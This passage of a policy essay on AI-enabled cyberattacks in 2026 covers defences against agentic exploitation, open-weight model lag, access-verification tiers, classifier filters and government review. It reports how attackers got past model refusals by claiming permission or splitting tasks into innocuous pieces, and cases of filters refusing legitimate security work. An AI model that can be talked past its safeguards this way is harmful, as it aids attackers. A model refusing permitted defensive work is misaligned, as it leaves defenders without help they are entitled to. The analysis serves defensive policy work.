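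Formal proof goes further by having programmers state precisely what the code must do and then prove mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that it always does so. If the statement rules out a kind of flaw, the proved code contains none for an attacker to find. But the proof doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down, and it holds only if the hardware behaves as described. The main exploit benchmarks use ordinary software such as V8 and Linux, so they provide no evidence about how well proved software resists agents.

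Removing or switching off software takes much less work than rewriting it. A server without the file-sharing service that the FreeBSD exploit targets is safe from that exploit. Mythos Preview's two priced Linux exploits both need a permission that administrators can switch off. Those who had already done so were protected from both attacks without knowing that either flaw existed. Unlike patching, these measures can protect against zero-days.

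### Protections that only slowed attackers down

Many protections in operating systems and browsers were meant to make attacks laborious rather than impossible, so that few people had the skill or patience to finish one. In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, the security researcher Mathias Payer argues that protections that rely on tedium are useless against agents. An agent runs its exploit, checks where it failed, improves it and tries again, and the tedium doesn't stop it. Payer expects exploits to become a cheap commodity, whereas Pesoli and colleagues expect the reliable ones to stay expensive.

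The ExploitGym results support the direction of Payer's argument, though "useless" is too strong. The standard protections blocked most exploits, even for the strongest model. But with them on, GPT-5.4 retained only 6% of its successes while Mythos Preview retained 29%, and newer models may well retain more.

Carlini and colleagues expect several hard barriers to remain important, including a technique that places the kernel's code and data at random locations in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where they are. Their own model got past it, but only by finding a second flaw that revealed the locations. A barrier is "hard" in this sense when patience isn't enough to get past it and the attacker needs another flaw. If each of two necessary flaws has a 10% chance of turning up in a search, both will turn up only about 1% of the time.

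A protection also has to be switched on and cover the right code. FreeBSD used the weaker version of a common safeguard against memory errors, which didn't cover the type of data involved in the 17-year-old flaw. FreeBSD didn't randomize the kernel's location in memory either. Owners can look for gaps like these without knowing of any particular vulnerability.

Some barriers held in published tests. In the spring, the Linux kernel's layers of defence kept Mythos Preview from exploiting flaws over a network. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones.

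Such results can go out of date quickly, because a barrier that stopped the best model six months ago may not stop today's. After the Zero Energy tests, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer, according to Constantin. Owners should therefore treat a model's failure to get past a barrier as evidence that the barrier adds to an attacker's costs, and keep further defences behind it.

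### What an intruder has to do in the open

An intruder who gets past the outer defences still has to explore the network, log in to other machines and copy data out. The victim's systems can record each of these steps, however the exploit was designed.

Defenders can therefore watch for unusual behavior. An accountant's login that suddenly queries every server on the network is suspicious even if the password is correct and no known exploit is involved. Defenders can also plant decoys, such as an administrator account that nobody uses. Staff have no reason to log in to it, so any attempt deserves attention. An agent that explores a network by trial and error is likely to run into some decoys unless it is good at recognizing them.

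One case from Project Glasswing shows that the same idea works outside computer networks. A criminal had taken over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer. The bank didn't need to know how the criminal got into the account, because the payment itself was suspicious.

This approach depends on somebody responding, which one of the two organizations in CISA's exercise never did. AI could help with this. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Carlini and colleagues also want models to sort alerts and follow several lines of investigation at once, because they expect more incidents than human teams can handle.

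An automated response can cause damage. A hospital security system that disconnects a machine after every suspicious login will eventually cut off a ward because a doctor forgot a password. Defenders can reduce the harm by automating only easily reversible steps, such as asking for a second proof of identity, and leaving drastic ones to people.

Separating systems gives defenders more chances to notice an intruder. If the office computers can't connect to the machines that control a factory, someone who breaks into an office computer has to find another way across. In the earlier example, an intruder had a 36% chance of completing 20 actions unnoticed. If separation doubles the number of actions to 40, the chance falls to 13%.

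Separation alone didn't protect the Zero Energy network. But nobody was responding to alerts there, so the extra steps only made the model use more time and tokens. The case for combining separation with monitoring therefore depends on the reasoning above and on exercises with human attackers.

If an attack succeeds, quick recovery limits the damage. An organization that keeps recent backups out of the intruder's reach, and whose staff have practised restoring them, can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. That makes attacking it less profitable, however cheap the exploit was. Backups don't help against criminals who threaten to publish stolen data, so organizations also need to limit how much data any one account can read.

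Little of this advice is new, as official agencies acknowledge. The New Zealand agency says the best defence against AI-written exploits is still effective security controls and ways to detect and contain malicious activity. The NCSC called its November post on agentic attacks *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Its response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, says AI models' rapid progress changes every organization's risk calculation. Organizations could reasonably postpone some measures when few attackers had the skill to exploit their weaknesses, but those measures are now worth paying for.

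### Who gains in the end

Anthropic expects defenders to gain the most eventually. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people feared when the tools first came into wide use, but they are now essential to defenders, who run them continuously on important open-source projects. On its launch page for Project Glasswing, Anthropic adds that models should help people write new software with far fewer flaws, and it hopes to give defenders "a durable advantage".

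Payer agrees about the direction but puts more weight on the present, arguing that agents currently favour attackers. Payer hopes that the many valid reports will eventually improve code quality, and considers automatic patching the most important thing to develop. Anthropic also warns that the transition will be difficult and that attackers could have the advantage in the short term, so Payer and Anthropic differ mainly in how confident they are that defenders will eventually gain the advantage.

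The case that AI search favors defenders is strongest for code that seldom changes. Such code has a limited number of flaws, and each fix removes one for every user who updates. If a given model eventually runs out of flaws to find, as antirez argues, the owner can search until it does, and an attacker with the same model will then find very little. Defenders also share the cost of searching, because one repair to a widely used library protects thousands of products. Rival attackers usually keep their exploits to themselves, so each pays for the same search.

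This argument depends on repairs keeping up, and so far they haven't. A better model can also find flaws that the previous one missed, so the search starts again, and new code brings new flaws. If people and models write code faster than anyone can check it, the number of flaws could grow even as the tools for finding them improve. The fuzzer comparison also has a weakness, because a fuzzer finds a crash but leaves the exploit to a human expert. That gave defenders time they wouldn't have against an agent that can do both.

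Defenders' options are likely to differ between kinds of software. A browser maker with paid engineers and automatic updates can find a flaw, fix it and protect most of its users within days. A hospital with old equipment may have no supplier left to write a patch. Carlini and colleagues advise owners of such systems to plan now for a serious flaw in an unsupported product, which may mean isolating or replacing it.

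The NCSC's warning in November concerned this second group. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years and says years of "tech on the cheap" have left organizations exposed. Many of them could not replace their old systems in two years even if they started today, so they will probably remain at risk much longer than browsers will.

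## What AI developers and governments can do

AI developers and governments try to limit attacks mainly by controlling who can use a model and what it will do for them. These measures depend little on reading a model's reasoning, so they would keep working if more of the search happened inside the model. Most of them fail once anyone can download an equally capable model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. By early November, anyone could download a Chinese model that does about as well as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at attacking simulated company networks.

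| Measure | What it acts on | Needs written reasoning? | Works on open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Who can use the model | No | No |
| User verification | Identity and credentials | No | No |
| Blocking of requests | What users ask for and what the model answers | No | No, because users can remove the block |
| Removing attack material from training | What the model learns | No | Yes, but the published effect is small |
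| Account-level detection | Patterns of use over time | It helps | No |
| Outside testing | What the model can do | No | Yes, but it only gives warning |

### About seven months of head start

Project Glasswing started on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave model access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. The aim was for the people responsible for widely used software to find and fix its flaws before attackers had a model as good. In June, Anthropic added 150 more organizations, some of them in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

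Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, predicted in April that other companies would release models similar to Mythos in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected such models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

Hosted models arrived sooner than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Glasswing began, and it solved three quarters as many ExploitGym tasks as Mythos Preview, though it did far worse on ExploitBench. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in early June, it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview with added safeguards, to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

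Attackers gain more from a model they can run privately, without filters. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. The head start over open-weight models therefore lasted about seven months from Glasswing's launch, or five from the release of Mythos 5.

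*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither got through Zero Energy. Such small differences could be luck, so the scores are better evidence that the two models are close than that Kimi is ahead. AISI puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, Kimi's ten attempts cost about $420, or about $140 per success. As before, no human defenders were watching.

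Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). But finding a flaw protects them only if someone fixes it, and open-source maintainers have fallen far behind on repairs. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

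The restrictions may also have kept attackers from using the strongest models, which would explain why Anthropic's September report includes no cyberattacks that used Mythos or Fable. But the report couldn't include attacks that Anthropic didn't detect.

### Deciding who is a defender

Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, users who verify their identity get fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with requests about one published flaw. An ordinary user who asks for an exploit gets a refusal or a harmless substitute, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. A verified defender gets a working demonstration to run on a private copy of the software. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, will test the exploit on a live system. OpenAI trained that model mainly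 to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a similar scheme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that an individual who wants the lowest tier, for defensive work, needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company aims to decide within two days. The middle tier allows exploit development and authorized break-in tests. It is open only to organizations, which must provide evidence such as professional certifications or a recognized testing accreditation and confirm that they run background checks. The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government and allows each organization up to 25 users.

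These checks address a weakness Talos found in attackers' prompt logs, where claiming to have permission was usually enough to get around a refusal. An accreditation that Anthropic can look up in a public registry is harder to fake than a claim of permission in a prompt.

A thief can still use a verified customer's account. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September report worked with stolen access keys for a month. Members of the new programme must replace their keys at least every seven days, so a thief would lose access within a week unless they also stole the replacement key. From 15 December, long-lived keys won't work even in the lowest tier.

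The main objection to such programmes is that a few companies decide who gets the best defensive tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview and that more than 200 companies and governments had access by June. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. A hospital outside the programme faces the same attackers as one inside it, and a security firm without access has to compete with rivals that have it.

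Opening the lowest tier to individuals partly addresses this objection, but the companies still set the rules and can withdraw access. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. That would address the objection more fully.

### Filters and the honest people they stop

Customers without verification have to get past filters, which are automatic classifiers that look for harmful requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the filters on the company's general models "block most cyber work". These filters work without the model's reasoning. OpenAI's filters stopped all of GPT-5.5's attempts at ExploitGym.

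A filter can miss an attack or block legitimate work, and companies have published very little about how often the second happens. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives but gives no rate. Without that rate, the perfect score on ExploitGym is hard to interpret, because a filter that blocked every security question would also get a perfect score.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) recounts a coding session in which safety classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5.5 partway through an answer and a weaker model took over. According to the on-screen notice, the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to security. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without having asked for anything suspicious.

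AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code to explain part of a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that was targeting Claude Code's own users. The model refused. The worm's makers already knew how it worked, so the refusal only hindered someone trying to understand it. But the same question could come from someone who wants to build a similar worm, and the filter can't reliably tell the two apart.

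Verification is meant to solve this, but Anthropic warns members that they may still get refusals for work their tier allows. In exchange for access, members also have to accept closer monitoring, as LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes. That may be hard to accept for a consultant whose clients don't want anyone keeping copies of their code.

Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would stop making exceptions and block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. This followed reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. The argument for a ban is that a weakness in a widely used encryption method can expose many programs at once, and replacing the method takes years. But Anthropic's own attack on HAWK led its designers to withdraw the scheme before anyone relied on it. Independent cryptographers who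 want to test other schemes this way will now have to use another company's model.

### Taking attack material out of the training data

The developer of an open-weight model can't verify its users or keep a filter in place, so it has to act before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

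The company then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each had up to three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with protections switched on. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts undid about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

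We can roughly estimate how much the drop would raise an attacker's costs. If all the tasks were equally hard, solving 90.5% of them within three attempts would mean a 54% chance of success per attempt, and solving 81% would mean about 43%. An attacker would then need an average of 2.4 attempts per exploit instead of 1.8, so the runs would cost a little over a quarter more. In ExploitGym, switching on standard protections made a GPT-5.5 exploit more than five times as expensive.

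Attackers can also choose another model. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Releasing Kimi without the cuts would have raised the best of these open scores by about five points, so the cuts kept roughly that much new ability from being released.

The simplest explanation for the small effect is that exploit writing depends mostly on general skill with code. Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to write exploits either. If this explanation is right, a developer can't remove much more of the ability without making the model worse at programming. Alternatively, Moonshot's filtering may have missed a lot of security material, and a single comparison isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. In either case, anyone who has the weights can undo the cuts by training the model further.

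Material missing from its training data may have held back Kimi K3 much more. The US government's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced attack work out of those outputs, which could explain why K3 was good at programming but poor at exploits. If so, the filters had a useful side effect, but it was brief, because K3.1 Pro came out three months later and solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's tasks as K3, even with the cuts.

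Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's results are consistent with this, since only OpenAI's Astra models have solved Zero Energy. But the standard is relative, so each time closed models improve, an open model can improve by the same amount a few months later and still meet it. Moonshot's stronger argument is that open weights also help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

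### Watching accounts

A filter that checks requests one at a time can miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces, as the 2025 espionage group did. A provider can also look for patterns across all of an account's requests. The model's written reasoning can help explain such a pattern, but the provider can detect the pattern without it and can also monitor the model's internal activity.

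Companies mostly publish the operations they caught, so we can't tell from their reports how many they missed. They can also detect attackers late. The espionage group had already broken into several organizations before it was detected. Zhang and colleagues calculated their 93% detection rate for accounts, so it doesn't measure how many real attackers a provider catches.

A provider needs records to look for patterns over time, but some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines such agreements with automated monitoring for misuse. Once the system is generally available, eligible customers will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. Losing an account's history would harm the detection of patterns over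 time more than losing the model's reasoning, because a provider without the history can't link one task to the next.

A group can also spread its work over several providers or, like the operators of exploit_agent, run some of the models itself, so that no single company sees the whole operation. If providers shared alerts, they could combine what each had seen and stop a banned user from moving to a competitor. There is little public evidence of how well this works.

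Sharing flags between providers would also spread mistakes. Most flagged conversations may be harmless, so if providers passed on every flag, an honest security tester could lose access to several companies' models because of one company's error. Sharing only cases that a person has confirmed would be safer but slower. Either way, providers would not see the part of an operation that runs on self-hosted models.

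### Washington steps in

CyberScoop reported that President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, hours after Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. Developers can then volunteer a model for review, which gives the government access up to 30 days before release.

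Ten days later, the government used export controls to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, probably because it couldn't quickly check their nationalities, and restored them on 1 July. Defenders also lost access during those 19 days.

OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

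There is a good case for some government role. A company that profits from releasing a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether the release is safe, and intelligence agencies know things about attackers that developers don't. Even Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which calls the new system arbitrary, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. A 30-day review can also give defenders time to prepare if they can use the model during that time, but it only delays the release if nobody can.

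Critics with quite different politics object to the government's approach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme is compulsory approval in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion, and adds that the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* treats the order as part of a pattern of broad executive discretion. Officials with that much discretion can favour one company over another, and a company can't easily challenge a decision if it doesn't know the rules.

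Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the test were public, its tasks could end up in training data, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on known flaws show how much memorization can inflate a result. But this risk only justifies hiding the tasks, so the government could still publish which models it reviews, how long a review may take, what happens to a model that does badly, and how a developer can appeal.

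The orders also apply only to companies under US authority. Stratfor warns that limits on American releases could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, two weeks after Anthropic's models returned. Restrictions on closed models can still gain time, but less when open-weight models are nearly as capable.

### Testing from outside

The UK has relied more on having its institute, AISI, test models and publish the findings. AISI tests American models with their safeguards off. OpenAI says it gave AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, early access to the specialized model GPT-5.4-Cyber. The tests measure what a model achieves, so they don't depend on its written reasoning. They also cover models from developers that the UK and the US can't control.

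The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, four days before its weights were due for release. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 didn't reach code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, whereas the strongest models did so on about 20 on average. K3 finished The Last Ones range in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits. Any reassurance from those results lasted only a few months, because K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on newer ranges by December.

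The most useful thing these tests measure may be how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI also found that open-weight models were cheaper. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. An attacker who waits a few months for an open-weight model may therefore get similar ability at a lower price, with no provider keeping records.

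GPT-6 Astra came out in September. If the lag holds, people will be able to download a model of similar strength between January and April 2027. Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to reach today's closed-model abilities in 2027. AISI based its July estimate of the lag on only two open-weight models, so the date could easily fall outside that range.
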